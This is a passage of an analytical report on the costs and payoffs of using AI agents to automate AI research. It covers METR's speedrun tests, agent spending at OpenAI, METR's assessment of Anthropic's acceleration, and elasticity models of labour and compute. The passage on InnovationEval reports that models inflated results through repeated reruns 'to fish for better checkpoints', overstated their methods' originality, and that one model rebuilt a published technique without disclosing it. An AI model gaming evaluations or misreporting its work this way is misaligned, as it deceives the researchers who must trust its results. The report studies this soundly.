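On a typical coding dataset, A-Train's program saved 50 minutes per run. The search for it took 23 GPU-hours of testing, so it broke even after 28 runs. The agent's tokens cost another $102, equivalent to 34 GPU-hours at $3 each, and including them moves the break-even point to about 69 runs. For a user who already had the faster torchtitan library, the program would save less than ten minutes per run and take about 360 runs to break even.

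A frontier developer does a final run once, but the run is so large that a single use can repay a costly search. The main uncertainty is whether the gain will transfer. The developer pays for the search and for human checking either way, so

expected net saving = chance of transfer × share saved × cost of the run − cost of search − cost of checking

Suppose a change would cut the computing cost of the $80 million run by 10%, or $8 million, if it works at full scale. The developer spends $2 million on it: $200,000 on agents and small experiments, $1.6 million on medium-sized runs to confirm the result, and $200,000 on people to check the code and data. If the change has a 50% chance of working at full scale, the expected saving is $4 million, or $2 million after costs. At a 25% chance, the developer breaks even. These costs are invented, but confirming a gain at scale would probably cost much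 more than finding it.

A change that yields a 1% gain, like AlphaEvolve's, is worth only $800,000 even if it is certain to work. At those prices, it would be worth testing only if, like AlphaEvolve's, it needed no long confirmation runs.

A bad change can also pass every test and do damage later. If there is a 5% chance that the developer has to repeat a fifth of the run, the expected loss is $800,000, which reduces the $2 million saving to $1.2 million. This risk is one reason human checking is hard to drop, even when it becomes the slowest step.

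The calculation omits a large potential gain. The final run accounts for only about a tenth of the $800 million of R&D compute in the worked example. A method that made all $800 million of compute 10% more efficient would be worth up to $80 million, and later models could use it too. General improvements are worth far more than tricks that suit one run, although agents often find the tricks first.

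### The budget at which people beat agents

METR has proposed a more direct comparison of cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement on a task. Agents achieve more than people below that budget but less above it, because they tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

METR measured the human effort needed to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the record from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had a language model estimate the effort behind the other entries. METR concluded that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

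METR's staff then gave agents a record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for tokens and GPU time. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster, giving it an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300. People spending the full $10,000 would have been expected to gain about 4%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, also appeared to make progress, but repeated testing confirmed none of it, so their horizons were zero.

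On these figures, a developer would do best to start with an agent and switch to people once an extra dollar gets more from people than from the agent. That point comes before the horizon, so the developer saves less than the $3,300 suggests. The quality of the agents' work reduces the saving further. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to adopt, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

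The estimate is very sensitive to what people's work costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if it took them $10,000. METR's human figure leaves out GPU time, which was a modest expense for the contestants. But the agents spent 70% to 90% of their budget on experiments, many of them probably wasteful. METR also didn't test people and agents working together, which is how most developers would use agents.

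### When the task needs a new method

These tasks all have a clear score and many known techniques to try, but other tests require agents to invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results from InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better post-training method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 an hour. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent paper, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

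On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for training time and excluded gains from illegitimate reruns, and even that remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation between them. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' write-ups also overstated how original and useful their methods were. Epoch AI's researchers therefore had to check every result themselves, which adds to the checking cost in the net-saving formula.

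The agents seem to have had trouble carrying out a delicate method as well as inventing one. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, still failed to match its result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the full text. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published technique without disclosing it. This evidence concerns a single technique, however, which may have been unusually difficult to reproduce.

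In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

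The study used two papers. For each, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for tokens, and credit for GPUs. It completed all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents proposed sensible directions, similar to those the authors had taken, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their token budget unused, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. When the researchers repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the model failed in much the same ways.

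Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. The grades were so low, though, that bias is unlikely to explain most of the result.

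METR found a similar weakness in November 2026. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Savings that need no new idea

Agents can make a model cheaper without producing a publishable discovery. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect rapid progress on efficiency, because it is easy to measure, and say that companies already use agents productively for this. In the Athanor campaign, every stage of the winning recipe was a known method, and the agents matched the vendor's model by combining these methods and adding some small fixes.

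Some of the fixes are clever. A-Train's agents tried to use four-bit numbers, which are fast but imprecise. Each group of 16 values shares one scale, so a single large value makes the other 15 less precise. The values only had to be added up, so their order did not matter, and an agent sorted them so that values of similar size shared a scale. This cut the error from 25% to 9.3%. The fix is engineering rather than a new theory of learning, but it still saves computing.

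Results are also improving quickly. In June, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reported that its best agent scored 26.9 on a post-training benchmark, against 51.1 for the vendors' versions of the same models. By October, the agents in Athanor had matched a vendor's version. The comparison is imperfect, because Athanor's agents had 32 GPUs for 104 hours and the earlier agent had one GPU for ten hours. But Athanor's agents also had a harder job, because they had to improve one model at six skills, while the earlier agent could train a separate model for each test. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubled every four months. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have.

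The low scores on these tests do not establish a lasting limit. A bigger problem for the optimistic case is that known techniques run out. Athanor's agents reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, and the next six points cost about $8,000 more. All four agents settled on the same main source of training data within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterwards.

Human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun followed a similar pattern. METR estimates that a 1% gain cost about $200 of labour early on, when contestants could borrow established techniques, and about $2,500 once they had used most of those up. An agent that is good at applying known methods will therefore save the most for developers who have not yet adopted those methods.

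## Measuring the effect inside leading developers

At a leading developer, agents work on many unfinished projects at once, alongside people and on shared chips. No company keeps a second research staff without agents for comparison, so nobody can isolate the saving as well as on a small task. The developers publish three other kinds of evidence: inputs (the agents' running time and its price), activity (the resulting work, such as writing code, running experiments and completing tasks), and results (the capability that the company's models gain per month).

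| Evidence | What it can establish about cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How much automation adds to the bill | Whether the work was worth the money |
| Activity | Which tasks people no longer have to do | Whether those tasks were holding research back, and what the extra experiments cost |
| Results | How much faster models improve | What the improvement cost, and what caused it |

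OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, next to a capability index. For a question about cost, lines of code and experiments are better treated as measures of activity, because a developer can pay for the computing to run twice as many experiments and learn nothing more from them.

### The price of OpenAI's agents

In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of tokens a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some researchers reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

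Agents' running time also grew. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. This is equivalent to each researcher having about one agent running around the clock in August and nearly two in October. But running time is a poor guide to useful work, since an agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a full workday to the count.

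Spending rose about fourfold between the two reports, while running time rose by a factor of only 1.8. The comparison is loose, because the spending figures are medians and the running times are averages. Typical researchers may have caught up with the heaviest users, or an hour of agent work may have become more expensive as researchers moved to newer models.

METR puts a junior AI researcher's pay at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day and $300,000 for a year of 250 working days. The median agent bill was about half of that in August and twice as much in October. However, OpenAI pays less than list price for its own tokens, by an amount that depends on its gross margin.

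| | At list price | At a 40% margin | At an 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cost per researcher per day | $2,400 | $1,440 | $480 |
| Agent cost per researcher per year | $600,000 | $360,000 | $120,000 |
| Multiple of a junior researcher's pay | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Annual pay at which agents for six people cost as much as four salaries | $900,000 | $540,000 | $180,000 |

The last row is based on a survey in OpenAI's November report. The median respondent (of 101) would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents would achieve as much as ten without, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7.

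The swap saves four salaries and adds six agent bills, so it saves money only if a researcher's annual pay is more than 1.5 times the annual agent bill. At list prices it would save money for a team of very highly paid researchers but not for a junior team, while at an 80% margin it would save money for both. But the respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and they don't pay for the tokens.

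### What the agents get done

OpenAI estimates how long each delegated task would have taken a person and how often agents complete it.

| Time a person would need | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling an agent's success rate can make delegation save time where it previously didn't. Suppose a researcher spends 45 minutes describing a three-hour task to an agent and checking the result, and has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the task takes the researcher just over three hours on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand. At 46%, it takes about 2.4 hours, or 21% less time than doing it by hand. The 45 minutes is an invented figure, and the calculation ignores any useful work from failed attempts.

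Better agents may not account for the whole improvement. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have learned what to delegate. Agents also often needed help with longer tasks. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

Success also varies a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Agents' checks on training runs could cut costs more by catching faults early, before they waste computing, than by saving people time.

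Agents also now provide some of the help that researchers used to give one another. OpenAI's staff posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its troubleshooting office hours because attendance had fallen. This saves time for both the experts who used to answer and the people who asked.

Automation probably increases the use of computing. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI links this to agent use but notes that its available computing also grew significantly over the period. Each additional experiment uses some of that computing, whether an agent or a person starts it.

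The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote in August. One researcher nevertheless had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

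Counts of code are even harder to turn into savings. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR (2026) argued in a July note that if agents made coding dramatically faster and extra code were also very valuable, engineers would have written far more than eight times as much. So either coding became much faster and the extra code is worth little, or coding became only moderately faster and the extra code is worth a lot.

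METR calculates that if extra code is worth little, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast. Engineers would then produce eight times the code in at most 35% of the time they used to spend coding, and use the rest of that time on whatever else limits research. The same eightfold increase in code could therefore come with very different savings.

People's own estimates vary just as widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Value is the better guide to cost, because agents speed up some work that a developer would otherwise have skipped. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these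 answers are too high.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

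The index weights each task by the share of staff time it takes up, which makes it more useful than a count of completed tasks. Unlike OpenAI's success rates, it also isn't limited to tasks that someone chose to delegate. But the ratings come partly from Claude. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index will be too high, although a consistent bias would have less effect on the trend since February.

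Even if the 26% figure is taken at face value, the direct saving is small. In the earlier worked example, staff made up 25% to 28% of the cost of a $1.1 billion model. If Claude's work replaced 26% of the staff and needed no supervision, the model would cost about 7% less, a saving of $70 million to $82 million. The agents in that example cost $96 million. Some of that may pay for experiments that people would have run anyway, but it's hard to justify the agents by the salaries they replace. To be worth the money, they have to improve methods, reduce wasted computing or speed up progress.

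### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Only results can show whether progress has become faster. The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

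METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual data requests. METR relied on records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself.

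The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, a developer would make nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in a year.

That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. One choice is whether to count models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that counting recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models also rule out the explanation that capability jumped once, with Claude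 Mythos, and then rose at the old pace. The public models alone leave that explanation open.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An estimate of 1.4 means that a year brings about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace, compared with about 23 months for an estimate of 1.9.

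METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a speed-up factor near 1.3 or 3. The best models are increasingly close to the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure. METR is also unsure how well the scores reflect wider real-world ability.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied 1.97. Both organisations were working from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

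Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates matter most for the question of cost, because they would help show how much less computing Anthropic now needs for a given capability, which a benchmark trend cannot show. The redacted evidence isn't conclusive either, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

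### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. AI would then contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, and everything else would contribute 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

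In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step argument to work out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capability comes from training compute and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
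2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not increase, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress on methods. That makes it four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace keeps growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about ten times.

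Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, far above the 1.7 times implied by OpenAI's survey. The two companies may differ, and informal estimates can be too high. But the second step may also be wrong, because it assumes that experiment compute followed its earlier trend.

Tadepalli disputes exactly that assumption. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also increase the computing it uses for experiments. Tadepalli uses this model of software progress, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

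software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

With R&D compute unchanged, a developer needs about 3.5 times the labour to double its software progress. If it also doubles its R&D compute, it needs only twice the labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% once growth in R&D compute is counted separately.

METR and Tadepalli can both be right about causes. If Anthropic bought more compute because agents had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole chain of events, but the company still had to pay for the chips. In the worked example, doubling R&D compute would add $800 million, well over twice the cost of the entire staff.

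The disagreement also affects how much agents can be expected to achieve without more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the roughly twofold speed-up as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep extra labour from having much effect. Davidson thinks computing power could still become the bottleneck later. If Tadepalli is right that R&D compute grew along with labour, this evidence is weaker, because Anthropic may have avoided an early bottleneck by buying more chips.

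Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. This and METR's finding could both be true, because a different company with different agents may have gained less. But anyone generalising from Anthropic would need to explain why another leading developer reported no significant speed-up.

### Faster research at a higher cost per model

To find the cost of its progress, a developer has to divide its spending by that progress, which none of these measurements does. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion a year on research and gains 10 points on a capability index. Agents then help it gain 19 points a year, the increase METR estimated for Anthropic.

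| Annual research spending | Points gained | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, before agents | 10 | $100 million |
| $1 billion | 19 | $53 million |
| $1.9 billion | 19 | $100 million |
| $4 billion | 19 | $211 million |

Progress becomes cheaper only if spending grows by a smaller factor than the rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year, as in the last row. That total includes computing for customers, so research spending may have grown more slowly, but the cost per point fell only if research spending grew by less than a factor of 1.9.

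Agents could save a developer money even if its cost per point rises. Without them, the developer in the last row might have gained only 12 points for its $4 billion, at $333 million each. In that case, agents would have cut the cost per point by more than a third, even though each point cost twice as much as the year before. To measure this saving, a company would need to estimate what it would have achieved with the same computing and no agents.

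The cost per model also depends on how often a developer releases models. If the developer in the example used to release one model a year and now releases two, each model costs $2 billion instead of $1 billion. Each is 9.5 points better than the last, about the same improvement as before.

Meanwhile, the cost of matching an older model could fall faster than it does now. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold efficiency gain per year, fitting two years of progress into one would cut the computing needed to reproduce last year's best model to about 6% of the original amount.

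## Converting cheaper research labour into a lower cost per model

Cheap agents reduce a developer's labour bill directly. They reduce its spending on experiment compute only if the developer can replace some experiments with more thought or run the same experiments on fewer chips.

### How far labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with an equation:

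*Ȧ* = *θA*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of a developer's methods and *Ȧ* is the rate at which it improves. The function *F* turns experiment compute, *K*, and labour, *L*, into research effort. θ is a constant, φ reflects whether discoveries get harder as methods improve, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but the effect of doubling labour alone depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

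A taxi company needs one driver for each car on the road. A second driver in the same car would add nothing, even if drivers' pay fell by 90%, so *s* is 0. A restaurant can use either people or machines to wash its dishes. If wages fell by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and the restaurant then used 1% more labour per machine, *s* would be 1. If it used 2% more, *s* would be 2. Economists call the inputs complements when *s* is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

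Suppose *s* is constant, the price of compute doesn't change, and a developer always chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute. The cost of a given amount of research then changes like this:

new cost ÷ old cost = [labour share × (new wage ÷ old wage)<sup>1−*s*</sup> + compute share]<sup>1/(1−*s*)</sup>

The "wage" is the price of a unit of research labour, whether a person or an agent supplies it. The shares are fractions of the original research bill. At *s* = 1 the exponent divides by zero, so the formula's limit applies instead: (new wage ÷ old wage)<sup>labour share</sup>.

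This example assumes that labour is 25% of research cost, slightly below its share in the earlier account of a $1.1 billion model, and that its price falls by 90%. At *s* = 0.5, the wage term is 0.1<sup>0.5</sup>, or 0.316. The bracketed sum is 0.25 × 0.316 + 0.75 = 0.829, and squaring it gives 0.69, so research costs 69% of what it did before.

| Elasticity *s* | Research cost after a 90% cut in the price of labour | Labour used | Compute used | Research cost if labour were free |
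|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | Unchanged | Unchanged | 75% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.6 times as much | 83% | 56% |
| 1 | 56% | 5.6 times as much | 56% | No floor |
| 2 | 31% | 9.5 times as much | 9% | No floor |

At *s* = 0, the developer still pays the whole compute bill even if labour is free. At 0.5, it can replace some compute with labour, but the cost never falls below 56% of the original. At 1 or more, the cost approaches zero as labour becomes free.

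The labour and compute columns help readers judge which savings are believable. At an elasticity of 2, a developer with 9.5 times the labour could do the same research on less than a tenth of the chips. That seems unlikely in a field where researchers learn mostly by training and testing models.

The $1.1 billion model's final training run cost $80 million, so research cost about $1.02 billion. Applying the table's percentages to the research cost lowers the model's total cost to about $870 million at *s* = 0, $780 million at 0.5, $650 million at 1 and $390 million at 2.

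### Whether labour will become 90% cheaper

The price of research labour that agents can do could plausibly fall by 90% within a few years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed task by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. If the price of agent labour of a given quality fell at the central rate, it would be 90% lower after two and a half years.

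Present savings look much smaller. On the earlier figures for OpenAI, agents may multiply each person's work by 1.7 and cost 0.4 times a junior researcher's pay, if the company's margin is 80%. A unit of labour then costs 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 82%, of its old price. With that 18% cut, the formula gives a 4% to 5% reduction in research cost at every elasticity in the table. The elasticity matters much only when labour is very cheap, because a developer barely changes its mix of inputs when prices move a little.

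Some of the labour may also stay human and expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, traces AI's effect on any research field to three things: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. Tadepalli has a formula for the extreme case in which agents are unlimited. A human staff can then multiply its output by at most

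(share of tasks only people can do)<sup>−1/(1−*s*)</sup>

In this formula, *s* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, for which Tadepalli uses 0.61. If agents can do half the tasks, the limit is about 5.9 times. Even if agents worked for free, they would have to be able to do at least 59% of the tasks to make research labour as a whole 90% cheaper. If they could do only 26%, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August, labour could become at most 54% cheaper.

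### What four companies' spending reveals

The only direct estimate of the elasticity between labour and experiment compute comes from Whitfill and Wu. They collected yearly data on headcount, wages, chip rental prices and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. They then measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If companies always choose the cheapest mix, the strength of that response is the elasticity.

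One version of the analysis counts all research compute alike. The other counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company could afford, on the theory that larger models need larger experiments.

| Data or method | Elasticity, counting total research compute | Elasticity, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
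| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative elasticity of substitution is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data can therefore imply that labour and compute are very good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58, or that they are not substitutes at all. If the price of labour fell by 90%, research would cost 23% of its old level with an elasticity of 2.58 and 78% with an elasticity of 0.

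The disagreement comes from how prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could easily replace labour. But frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the frontier run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of the frontier run costs five times as much. If people could easily have replaced such experiments, the share of companies' money spent on staff should have risen, but it fell.

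Both versions have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which suggests the ratio was far too low. A constant error wouldn't matter, because the method relies on changes over time, but if the true ratio drifted, both estimates could be wrong. The risk is greater for the version with frontier-size experiments, because a fixed ratio means the number of such experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

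The version with total compute fails a different check. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs would not change the elasticity much, but doing so moves it from 2.58 to −0.10. This version also leaves out the effect of better algorithms, which let each chip do more useful experiments. Including that effect would bring the 2.58 estimate closer to 1, but not below it.

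Whitfill and Wu call the results of their robustness tests qualitatively similar, but the elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. Below 1, research cost has a floor, however cheap labour becomes. At 0.89, though, that floor is only 7% of the original cost, and a 90% cut in the price of labour brings research cost to 59% of the original, close to the 56% at an elasticity of 1.

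The data also end before AI agents did much research. They show what companies did when human labour became relatively expensive, whereas automation makes labour cheap and changes its quality and speed.

### Later estimates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive. Later work has mostly borrowed an elasticity from elsewhere. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and tests values from 0 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67. These values draw on estimates for labour and capital across the whole economy. Tadepalli also uses 0.61 to describe how easily agents substitute for people and leaves experiment compute out of the model, so the figure cannot show whether labour can replace experiments.

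The formula for software progress in the previous section, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute, assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. It also gives labour a surprisingly large role. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, adding 1% more of an input increases research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. An exponent of 0.55 would therefore fit a company that spent 55% of its research budget on labour, about twice the share in the $1.1 billion example.

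The gap could arise because the exponent is too high or because developers spend too much on chips. Developers may also be unable to hire as many good researchers as they want at current pay, in which case agents are worth more than the salaries they replace. The explanation matters a lot because, at a labour weight of 55%, the 90% price cut would reduce research cost to 28% of its original level rather than 56%.

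### The case for a compute bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Davidson, sets out and then disputes the argument that, with a fixed stock of chips, progress eventually slows however many agents a developer has. According to this argument, machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers need experiments to find out which ideas will succeed. Extra labour can make those experiments less wasteful, but only up to a point, and each further improvement takes more of them as easy discoveries run out.

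Epoch AI researchers quantified the argument using an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought calculates that, at this elasticity, unlimited labour could speed up AI research by a factor of at most about six if labour and compute start out equally important. If labour makes up 25% of research cost, the limit would be about two.

Forethought considers 0.7 too low. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while agents could change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because companies reorganise their work around the cheap input. And counting workers leaves out the effect of smarter ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers, in a survey cited in the note, was that progress would be about six times as fast if all of a company's researchers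 were as good as its best. Forethought's own range corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

This dispute matters greatly for whether runaway AI progress is possible without new hardware, which is what both sides were arguing about, but much less for cost. A 90% cut in the price of labour reduces research cost to 64% of its original level at an elasticity of 0.7, 61% at 0.83 and 56% at 1, a range of eight percentage points.

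### How agents could reduce the need for compute

If better screening raises the share of tested ideas that work from one in ten to one in five, each success takes half as much compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts can. Agents can also stop hopeless runs early. But the agents in METR's speedrun test spent most of their budget on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, so agents don't yet save compute reliably.

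**Learning from smaller experiments.** Researchers already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones. A developer that could test ideas at a thousandth of the frontier scale instead of a hundredth would cut the compute for each test by 90%. But small experiments can miss what matters at scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so a developer that tested only at small scale would have undervalued it.

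Forethought argues that frontier-size experiments can't be essential, because algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago. That is a good reason to doubt an elasticity of zero. But Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly over the same period, and some apparent algorithmic progress may have depended on it.

Agents could make models cheaper to produce by keeping chips busier. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in AI research, including watching runs for problems and keeping large clusters healthy, well used and quick to recover. If agents doing this work raised utilisation during experiments from 15% to 20%, the same experiments would take 25% less chip time. In the $1.1 billion example, which includes $720 million of compute outside the final run, that would save $180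 million, well over half the cost of the staff.

Savings like these can matter more than cheaper labour because compute costs more than labour. Even at *s* = 0, cutting the compute for each experiment by 30% saves 22.5% of research cost, the same as making labour 90% cheaper.

### Limits on using more labour and more chips

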